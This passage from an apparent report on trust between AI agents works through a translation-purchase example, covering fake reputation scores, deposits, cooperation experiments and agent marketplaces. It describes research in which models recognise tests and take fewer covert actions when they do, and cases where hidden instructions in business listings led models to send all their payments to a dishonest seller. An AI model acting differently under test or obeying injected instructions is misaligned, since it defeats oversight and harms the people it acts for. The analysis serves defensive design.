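| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one feedback record, in US dollars | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

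Most registrations are not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% never pointed to a description file, and about half came from transactions that registered many agents at once. One trading agent's description was used for 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. The second row counts services that the files declare, so the share that work could be lower, although the study's abstract calls them live. Some placeholders are legitimate, since a platform may reserve identities for its users.

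#### Why the scores mean so little

The scores often measure different things. Reviewers have used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry's summary takes a plain average of whatever records the user selects, and the contract accepts very large positive or negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to 0.

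Capping scores at 100 would stop that attack but not a slower one. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target τ, an attacker needs

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five to reach 90. Among agents with ratings that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100, the typical one needed only one.

The costs in the table are transaction fees for one feedback record. At those rates, the 30 invented reports that took the translation agent from 0.75 to 0.93 would cost about 8 cents on Base and $1.65 on Ethereum, plus a little for any new accounts. Xiong and colleagues find that the median agent with traceable payments on Base had received 259 times the fee for one record there, but this was only 70 cents in total. The comparison shows that manipulation is cheap, but not that anyone has made much money from it.

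#### How sure is the finding of coordination?

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account. They grouped accounts that led back to the same first funder, directly or through a chain of accounts. They did not count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

This method can flag honest people who aren't coordinating. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first money from the same ordinary account, and a company might fund many accounts for employees who then review agents independently. The method can also miss a careful operator who funds each account by a different route. Xiong and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general finding.

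Some groups of reviewers behave in ways that are hard to explain as honest reviewing. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts then became inactive. The operator funded the accounts through a smart contract, so the researchers had to trace the money separately.

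Coordinated feedback can raise or lower an agent's score. Among agents with both reviews flagged as coordinated and other reviews, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A claim of payment doesn't guarantee that a review is genuine, because nobody verifies the claim. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the feedback that claimed a payment, the same share as for feedback with no evidence.

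#### Possible repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose that the registry separate reserved names from working agents and define a unit and range for each kind of score. They also want it to use a median or a trimmed average, limit each reviewer's weight, and require evidence of a payment or completed task. Reviewers could stake money that they would lose if a dispute went against them, and a default filter could treat accounts with the same funder as one.

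The repairs work better together. A few extreme ratings barely move a median, but a median is unreliable where most of the ratings are fake, as seems to be the case on Base. Even if reviewers must prove they paid, an operator can pay its own agent $200, write a glowing review and lose only the transaction fee. A 10% marketplace commission would add $20 to the cost of each such review. But honest customers would pay the commission too, and nobody has yet tested all the repairs together against attackers who adapt to them.

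### What a record is worth after an update

Even an honest record describes the past, and the model behind the agent may have changed since. Suppose the translation agent has 90 good reports and 10 bad ones, for a score of 0.89, and its operator replaced the model yesterday. If the purchasing agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the new version behaves like the old one, and otherwise treats it as unknown, its estimate is

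0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70.

That is below the 0.75 it needs. It should pay only if it is at least 64% confident that the old record still applies.

Reports on the firm's refunds should remain more useful after the change than reports on the quality of its Korean, so a registry could label each report with a version and a type of conduct. Giving reports less weight as they age, as Cairn does, is only a rough substitute. It discounts good evidence about an agent that hasn't changed and still counts last night's reports about a model that the operator replaced this morning.

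A record can also pass to a new owner. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so a firm with an excellent record could sell its identity to a cheat, who would get the name and the feedback attached to it. The purchasing agent should check when the owner last changed and give little weight to feedback from before then.

### Testing single properties

A new or updated agent can take a test before it has a record. Many experiments with language models use the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game because the results are easy to score. But those results only weakly predict what a translation agent will do with a real customer's money. The games are much simpler than most real deals, and small changes in wording can alter a model's choices. A model may also repeat the usual answer to the prisoner's dilemma from its training data.

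An agent can also seem cooperative because it lacks skill. A model that hasn't detected an opportunity to gain by cheating will look honest until a better version detects it. This could explain why the chat models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment sometimes kept helping when it wasn't to their advantage, but the experiment doesn't show whether they missed the opportunity or favored helping.

Some researchers who study cooperation between AI systems therefore propose testing one property at a time. These properties include keeping commitments even when doing so leaves the agent worse off, judging whom to trust, recognising norms and resisting exploitation. The work involves finding out how a property changes what happens when agents interact, and measuring how far a particular agent has it.

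A tester could check whether an agent keeps a commitment when breaking it would earn more money. For example, the translation agent accepts a $200 job, and then another customer offers $230, $300 or $600 for a rush job that would fill the same hours. The tester varies the wording, the type of document and whether the first customer could discover the reason for a delay. If the agent keeps its promise at $230 and $300 but breaks it at $600, the purchasing agent learns roughly how high a competing offer must be before the translation agent breaks its word. The purchasing agent could then avoid it during busy periods or ask for a larger deposit.

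Testing one property in many settings also makes it easier to tell honesty from general ability. If the agent breaks its promise, the tester can check whether it remembered the promise and understood that it couldn't do both jobs. Better memory would help an agent that forgot, but not one that remembered and took the money anyway.

Testing an agent for a list of properties may miss an important one, and properties can combine in unexpected ways. An agent that always keeps its commitments will also carry out its threats, so it could be a good supplier but a dangerous opponent. Staged deals are still useful for checking predictions. If tests suggest that two agents will cooperate, a realistic staged negotiation can show whether they do.

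#### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested how well entrants' agents cooperated with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. Concordia is a simulation where agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model works out the consequences. The scenarios included friends choosing a pub, traders haggling over a price and workers deciding whether to strike. Agents earned points by finding outcomes that benefited both themselves and others.

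The organisers found large gaps between what the agents could do and what reliable cooperation would require, especially where an agent had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The models are now old, so today's agents would probably do better. The contest's design is more relevant to the purchasing agent than a repeated prisoner's dilemma is, because the purchasing agent also has to deal with a stranger in a situation nobody rehearsed. But you can't tell from a low total score whether an agent was unwilling to cooperate or just bad at persuading others. Tests of single properties can help distinguish the two.

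### When the agent can tell that it is a test

A test is good evidence only if the agent would behave the same way on a real job. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often tell tests from real use. They gave the models records of conversations and tasks from both and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

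Recognising a test does seem to affect how models behave. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training cut the rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But the models' written reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

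In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A test of honesty can be weakened if untrustworthy agents recognise it. Suppose 60% of translation agents are trustworthy, and these pass the test 95% of the time. Untrustworthy agents pass 20% of the time if they don't recognise the test, and 95% if they do.

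| Share of tests that untrustworthy agents recognise | Their pass rate | Chance that an agent that passes is trustworthy | Chance that an agent that fails is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 88% | 9% |
| 40% | 50% | 74% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 27% |

When untrustworthy agents recognise 80% of the tests, a pass barely raises the probability that an agent is trustworthy above the original 60%. Once they recognise more than about 37% of the tests, a pass no longer raises it to the 75% needed for the urgent deal. A failure remains informative, so a test that agents often recognise can still rule some of them out.

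Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using real documents, realistic prices and ordinary delays. A small paid trial is even harder to recognise because it is a real job, but an agent that plans to cheat on a large contract may still do the small one well. A marketplace could avoid this by having a Korean reader check a random selection of full-price jobs after delivery, so that the agent wouldn't know in advance which jobs the reader would check. If the reader checked one job in twenty and nobody else noticed bad work, the penalty for being caught would have to be more than 20 times the gain from cheating on one job to make cheating unprofitable.

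## Deciding how far to rely on an agent

By now the purchasing agent may have a credential, a record of past jobs and a test result for the translation agent. It has to combine them into one probability, compare this with the threshold for relying on the translation agent, and decide how much money and information to put at risk.

### Combining signals

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that an agent is trustworthy divided by the probability that it isn't. If 60% of translation agents are trustworthy, the starting odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often trustworthy agents send it than untrustworthy ones do. In the urgent deal, 90% of trustworthy agents and 30% of untrustworthy ones send the signal, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

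One such signal raises the odds to 4.5, a probability of 0.82, as before. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises them to 13.5, or 0.93. If the second signal repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.82. For example, a marketplace might give a "trusted" badge to every agent with good reviews. A purchasing agent that treats the badge and the reviews as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice.

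A missing signal is also evidence. Only 10% of trustworthy agents lack this signal, compared with 70% of untrustworthy ones, so its absence divides the odds that an agent is trustworthy by 7. An agent that has one signal and lacks the other has odds of 4.5/7, a probability of 0.39. A purchasing agent that considered only what the translation agent chose to show would estimate the probability at 0.82.

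#### Judging whether two signals are independent

Two signals can occur together because trustworthy agents tend to have both, even if neither repeats the other's evidence. Multiplying their strengths as evidence is correct only if having one signal does not make the other more likely among trustworthy agents or among untrustworthy ones.

Suppose a marketplace knows of 100 cheats, of which 30 had a badge and 30 had good reviews. If the two signals were independent among cheats, about 9 of the 30 badge holders would also have had good reviews. If 24 of them did, good reviews add almost no evidence beyond the badge. Among badge holders, 90% of trustworthy agents have good reviews, but so do 80% of cheats. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.125, and good reviews raise the probability that a badge holder is trustworthy from 0.82 to about 0.84.

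The purchasing agent will rarely have such data. It can instead work out what a cheat would have to do to produce each signal, and count two signals as one if the same trick produces both. Fifty reviews from accounts first funded by the same source should count as closer to one review than to fifty. But a firm's entry in a company register and a good sample translation are largely separate evidence, because faking one doesn't help a cheat fake the other.

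Two AI checkers may also make the same mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that dependence on a few underlying models can make many agents fail together. A second opinion from a checker built on the same model as the first is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the purchasing agent can't tell how far two signals overlap, it should check whether it would make the same decision if it counted them as one.

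### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong distinguish six reasons one agent might have to rely on another. Each depends on assumptions that can fail.

| Basis | What the customer relies on | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential | The issuer is trustworthy, and the credential belongs to the agent's key | The issuer is careless or slow to revoke it, or customers apply it to work it doesn't cover |
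| Claim | The agent's description of itself | The agent is honest, or others will expose false claims | The agent overstates its skills, or its model invents them |
| Proof | Signed logs, attestation or a mathematical proof about a computation | Somebody can specify what to prove, and the cryptography and hardware are sound | The agent proves that it correctly followed a harmful rule, or logs only its good actions |
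| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats | The agent cares about the money, and somebody can establish fault | Cheating pays more than the deposit, or the agent colludes with the judge |
| Reputation | Reports from earlier customers | Reports are honest, and agents keep their names and want future business | Cheats buy reviews, change names, or behave well until a large job comes along |
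| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | The customer can identify dangerous actions and block them | The agent escapes the limits, or does harm within them |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and that high-impact actions should require proof and stake. They would use credentials to identify agents and reputation to rank them, but wouldn't let a good reputation replace a safety check.

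A good record may not be enough reason to rely on an agent, mainly because language models can change their behaviour in the middle of a job. Suppose a translation agent with an excellent record opens a contract that contains a hidden command to send a copy elsewhere. The record only covers what the agent did before it read that command. Proof that no file left a protected machine would cover the current job. A deposit that the operator would lose after a leak wouldn't stop the leak, but it would give the operator a reason to guard against such commands.

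Both safeguards have drawbacks. Proofs take time and computing power, may need special hardware, and require somebody to specify exactly what the agent must prove. An attacker can also overload a verifier by sending it proofs that take a lot of computing power to check. Deposits favour rich firms, and forfeiting a deposit doesn't undo the harm. Hu and Rong acknowledge these drawbacks, so they want proofs only for high-impact steps. They base their argument on a comparison of designs and ran no experiments to test whether the combination works.

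The proposal also falls short for translation, because no mathematical proof can establish that the Korean has been understood correctly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a task until somebody can check the result of each part, and only then delegating it. A program could compare the names, dates and sums in both versions of the contract, and a lawyer who reads Korean could check the penalty clause, but much of the text would remain unchecked. This method works better for software, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

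### What a deposit has to cover

A large enough deposit can partly replace knowledge of the other agent. Suppose cheating brings an agent *g* more than honest work, somebody detects the cheating with probability *d*, and a detected cheat loses a deposit *D*. Cheating then changes the agent's average earnings by *g* − *dD*. This is negative when

*D* > *g*/*d*.

If the translation agent would gain 100 by cheating and the chance of detection is 0.2, the deposit must exceed 500. The purchasing agent then doesn't have to find out whether the translation agent is honest, because even a selfish one earns more by doing the work. The purchasing agent still needs evidence that the translation agent can translate Korean. The deposit also won't stop a competitor that is willing to lose it to ruin the deal.

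Withholding the fee reduces the deposit needed to deter cheating. If a third party holds a fee of 200 until somebody has checked the work, a detected cheat loses the fee as well as the deposit, so the deposit only has to exceed 300. Better detection reduces the deposit even more. At a detection rate of 0.5, only 200 has to be at risk, and the fee covers that without any deposit.

A deposit must also back only one job at a time. If the translation agent uses the same 500 to back ten jobs, it can gain 1,000 by cheating on all of them and lose at most 500.

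#### When the parties dispute the verdict

The formula assumes that only cheats lose their deposits. Suppose the judge also wrongly blames an honest agent with probability *f*. Honest work now loses *fD* on average, so it is better than cheating only if

*D* > *g*/(*d* − *f*).

With *d* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.1, the minimum deposit doubles to 1,000 and an honest agent loses an average of 100 per job, so many honest agents would leave the market. If the judge blames honest agents as often as cheats, no deposit is large enough.

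Such mistakes are easy to make in translation, since two competent translators can disagree about a penalty clause. A customer could also complain about good work to collect the translator's deposit. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the work counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and puts up a deposit equal to the translator's. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

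If the loser forfeits its bond to the winner, a false challenge loses money on average as long as the panel is right more than half the time. But a customer with a genuine complaint about a loss of 100 may have to post a bond of 500 to pursue it. After the challenge period, a customer who discovers an error can damage the translator's reputation but can't claim the deposit.

Hu and Rong want the parties to agree in advance on faults that anyone can verify, such as "no file arrived by 8 a.m." rather than "the translation is poor." The parties also have to decide how to treat honest mistakes. If the translator loses its deposit for every mistake, careful agents may refuse difficult contracts, but taking the deposit only for deliberate cheating leaves carelessness unpenalized.

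### Do language models respond to incentives?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether language models cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two because it played both with and without reasoning first. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested it with every combination of partners in four games:

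- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the payment table.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
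- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it in a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally, including any who put nothing in.

With no further rules, the models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time.

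The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, the players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

With mediation, a player can let a third party choose its action according to a plan that everyone has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is for the third party to cooperate if both players hand over their decisions and to defect if only one does. When one player has handed over its decision, the other gets a payoff of 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by playing for itself.

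A contract adds payments between the players that depend on what they do. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector now gets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, more than the 1 it would get by also defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which proposal to use.

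Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires that further rounds be likely enough. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict what the models will do. The table gives the models' average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

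| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | All four games | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | Not tested |
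| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best overall, but most of their advantage over repetition came from the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. The two games most like the translation deal are the prisoner's dilemma, where repetition worked nearly as well, and the trust game, where it worked better.

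But cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, and the purchasing agent may never meet the translation agent again. Strangely, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, their average payoff also fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable. Zhu and colleagues saw much more cooperation when agents could send messages about each other, so a bare list of past actions may be a poor way to present a record.

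The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that scored well became more common. Without a mechanism, cooperation was already rare and nearly disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it became almost complete, because models that were good at using these mechanisms outscored the rest. GPT-4o often failed to use the mediator and averaged 0.24 under mediation, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning.

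An agent can end up worse off under a contract even when the contract produces cooperation. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The results varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The purchasing agent should therefore check what a contract makes it pay in every outcome, including those it doesn't expect.

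These games leave out much of what makes the translation deal difficult. The players' actions are never in doubt, so nobody has to prove that a translation was bad, and contract payments always go through. The players also move at the same time, whereas the translation agent can decide whether to work after it has the money. These simplifications probably favour contracts, which depend on somebody establishing what happened. The study didn't include agents built or trained for negotiation, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Cooperation between the players may also harm everyone else. Two translation firms could use the same kind of contract to keep their prices high.

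### Extending reliance in steps

The purchasing agent can also start by giving another agent a small job and rely on it for more later. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. An agent that others have little reason to trust can handle only small sums under close supervision, while one with a strong record works with fewer checks.

Hu and Rong suggest small trials for agents that have offered only a description of themselves. A cheat may do a small job well to win a large one, so the limit on the next job should depend on what the agent would lose by cheating as well as on how many jobs it has finished. Suppose the translation agent makes a profit of $20 a job and expects ten more jobs if it behaves well. Cheating would lose it $200 in future profit, so it has no financial reason to cheat for $150, but it does for $2,000, even after fifty good translations.

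#### Limits on value and access

With AP2, the payment protocol that runs alongside A2A, a principal can sign a mandate that caps what its agent may spend. The cap limits the principal's loss but doesn't guarantee the work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2 has no built-in way to hold a payment until the work passes a check, or to recover the payment afterwards. The agents would need a separate program or service for that.

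Access should be as narrow as the job allows. The translation agent could receive permission to open one contract when it starts work, and lose that permission when it delivers the translation. Hu and Rong also suggest letting a new agent read but not change anything at first. This does little to protect a confidential contract, because reading it is enough to do the damage.

#### Monitoring and withdrawal

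An agent that buys a translation from another agent can check only the finished text or check the work as it proceeds. Checking along the way takes more effort and may expose the translation agent's private methods, but it reveals problems sooner. If a 60-page contract arrives in batches of ten pages, the purchasing agent can stop the work after the first bad batch. If the translation agent hires a subcontractor, it can send the purchasing agent a signed report on the subcontractor's work. The purchasing agent then depends on how well the translation agent checks that work.

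Human supervision has limits too. If the purchasing agent asks an employee to approve every batch, the employee may soon approve them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to request approval mainly for decisions with high stakes or high uncertainty.

They also want an agent's permissions to end automatically if its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. The response should depend on whether anyone can undo the harm. If a batch is late, the purchasing agent can give the remaining pages to a backup translator it chose in advance, but after a suspected leak it should stop the job and call a human. If the rules react too quickly, one late page could send the contract back and forth between two mediocre translators. A waiting period before each change would prevent this.

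In their paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues note that tools for undoing an agent's actions are useful even if few others adopt them. But such tools can't make anyone forget a contract. Hu and Rong would also put an agent back on probation after a major update or a change of owner.

Tomašev and colleagues present a design but do not test it. They also acknowledge that for short, routine tasks, negotiating and checking may take more effort than the work is worth.

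### The decision at three stakes

Suppose a failed translation would cost the company $10, $1,000 or $100,000, and a good one would save it $5, $200 or $2,000 respectively compared with hiring a human translator. The possible loss grows faster than the saving, so the threshold for relying on the agent rises.

| | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Supplier's email | Ordinary supply contract | Confidential contract with a large penalty clause |
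| Saving if the work is good | $5 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Probability needed | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| With one signal (0.82) | Rely | Don't rely | Don't rely |
| With two independent signals (0.93) | Rely | Rely | Don't rely |

**When $10 is at stake,** one signal is enough, and relying on the agent is worth about $2.27 on average. Even a perfect check of the translation would be worth at most $1.82, because all it could do is remove an 18% chance of losing $10. The purchasing agent should verify the signature automatically, pay on delivery if it can, and do without a deposit or a human reader.

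**If a bad translation would cost $1,000,** relying on the agent after one signal loses about $18 on average. A second independent signal turns this into a gain of about $117, so it matters here whether the badge and the reviews come from the same source. A Korean reader who charges $40 and catches 80% of bad translations before they do harm would be worth hiring. The reader would cut the expected loss from $69 to $14 and raise the average gain to about $132 after the fee.

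If a reader checks the translation, the client doesn't need a deposit from the translation agent. Suppose the agent could save $100 by skipping its own proofreading, and the reader has an 80% chance of catching this. To make skipping a losing choice on average, the agent must have more than $100/0.8, or $125, at risk. Withholding a $150 fee until the reader approves the work is enough.

At $100,000, even three independent signals reach only 0.976, just below the 0.980 needed. A deposit wouldn't solve the problem either. If a competitor would pay $20,000 for the contract and the chance of tracing the leak is 0.1, the deposit would have to exceed $200,000, which no translation firm would put up for an ordinary fee.

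The company would do better to reduce what it can lose. It can remove names and prices from the text, have the agent work on a machine that can't send files out, and pay a lawyer to check the penalty clause before anyone signs. Suppose this costs $600 and cuts the possible loss to $10,000. A good translation now saves $1,400 and a bad one loses $10,600, so the threshold falls to 0.88. Two independent signals are enough to reach it, and the average gain is about $570. If the safeguards leave more than about $18,300 at risk, the company should hire a human translator.

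Even this may be too optimistic, because a valuable secret attracts cheats that would ignore a $10 email. If the starting odds for this job are 0.5 instead of 1.5, two independent signals raise the probability to only 0.82. In that case, the company should hire the human translator even with the safeguards in place.

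## How reliance on signals goes wrong

The company's decision at each stake depends on how often cheats send a given signal, and that rate can change once customers start acting on the signal.

### Imitation

In the urgent deal, 60% of translation agents are trustworthy and 90% of those send the signal. If a share *q* of the untrustworthy agents send it too, the probability that a sender is trustworthy is

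0.54 / (0.54 + 0.4*q*).

The purchasing agent needs 0.75, and the formula gives exactly that when *q* is 0.45.

| Share of untrustworthy agents that send the signal | Chance that a sender is trustworthy | Chance that an agent without the signal is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 45% | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.75 |

At 90% the signal carries no information, and above that it is a bad sign.

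A signal is worth faking because customers rely on it. Suppose a cheat gains 2 when a customer pays it, as in the payment table, and faking the signal costs 0.5. Every cheat should fake the signal if all customers pay on seeing it, but none should if no customers do. The market can settle at a point where 45% of cheats fake the signal and customers pay one sender in four. A cheat then earns 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average from faking, which just covers the cost. Customers also gain nothing on average from paying a sender, so the signal is worthless to them. Honest senders lose three-quarters of the work they could have had. If the cost of faking falls to 0.1, customers pay only one sender in twenty.

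Imitation also undermined the tags in Roberts and Sherratt's simulations and the scores in the ERC-8004 registries. It can undermine tests too, if cheats recognise them.

Counting the agents that send a signal is a poor way to detect imitation. As the share of cheats that send it (*q*) rises from 30% to 45%, the share of all agents that send it rises only from 66% to 72%. A marketplace would learn more from the share of senders that are cheats, which rises from 18% to 25%. It could measure that share by checking senders' jobs at random, and it could require a deposit to make the signal more expensive for cheats.

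### Trust seals and the browser padlock

Two well-documented failures come from people's use of the web. Similar failures might occur among agents, though agents may read signals differently.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied seals that websites display to show that an outside organisation has approved their practices. He compared the seals on about half a million popular sites with results from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for junk mail, spyware and similar problems. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to carry the seal, the same situation as in the bottom row of the table. The seal therefore gave customers no reason to think a site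 was safe, although a site with the seal was still very probably safe.

TRUSTe collected fees from the sites it certified and relied mainly on their self-assessments. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy also rose, from none of the first 28 to 1.8% by January 2000 and 3.4% by January 2006. These percentages are lower than 5.4% probably because they include less popular sites. Edelman had no old test results, so he judged the early members by their later behaviour. He attributes the rise to some customers learning slowly, which let worse sites profit for years from the good name that reputable early members had given the seal.

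TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both sides' figures could be right. Rejecting 12% of applicants isn't enough if bad sites are much keener to apply than good ones. SiteAdvisor, which had Edelman on its advisory board, also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending customers hundreds of emails a week. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what customers cared about, not that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

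A stricter privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better: only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few cases the difference from other sites could be due to chance. Its checks were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants. A certifier of translation agents would face the same choice between checking properly and certifying many agents. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and publishing complaints about the sites they certify. Either would give a certifier a reason to reject cheats even though it would lose their fees.

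The padlock in the browser's address bar correctly showed that the connection to a site was secure, but many people took it to mean that the site was honest. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, all at Google, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% thought the padlock meant just a secure connection. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections.

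This was dangerous because a dishonest site can have a secure connection too. Google said that nearly all phishing sites, which impersonate other sites to steal passwords, displayed the padlock, according to TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning*. The FBI had told people in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a padlock, and Google decided to replace it with a neutral settings icon, as iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports.

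A signed agent card can lead to the same mistake. If the purchasing agent's software reports a valid signature as "verified", the model may treat the translation agent itself as verified. A more exact report would be "Nobody has altered this card since the holder of this key signed it. The quality of the agent's work is unknown."

### Credulity

Agents can also accept claims they could have questioned. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors and negotiate with the businesses' agents. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as a particular dish and live music, at the lowest price. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

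The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The order of businesses in search results mattered much less, at least for the stronger models.

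Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible when all the offers are alike or time is short. But the agents also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents accept early offers from them.

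In the translation market, this habit would help cheats, because an agent that doesn't intend to do the work can quote a price without reading the contract. It would also raise prices. If quotes are spread evenly between $150 and $250, the first one averages $200 and the lowest of three averages $175. The purchasing agent can collect offers until a fixed time, then shuffle them before comparing them. If a different order changes its choice, it isn't really comparing the offers.

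The researchers also let some businesses hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions or make false claims, including invented credentials, fake reviews and warnings about competitors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini was vulnerable to the more forceful hidden instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. Hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and the two smaller models also paid more to businesses with invented credentials or reviews.

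All of these models are at least a year old, so the differences between them are more useful than the exact rates. A market can contain both resistant and gullible buyers, and a cheat only needs to find the gullible ones. Every participant in this market was an AI agent, so the experiment can't show whether a model believes another agent more readily than it would believe a person making the same claim.

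Most of the false claims were about things the customer's agent could have tried to check. A customer's agent can limit the damage from false claims and hidden instructions by leaving payment to a separate program that accepts only a price, a payee and a verified credential.

### Favoritism

A model's preference for an offer may also depend on whether a human or a model wrote it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions, then chose between a human-written and a model-written text about the same item. The researchers showed each pair in both orders.

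To find out whether the models' texts were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each text. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written text.

| Item | Text by GPT-4: models' choice | People's choice | Text by GPT-3.5: models' choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
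| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

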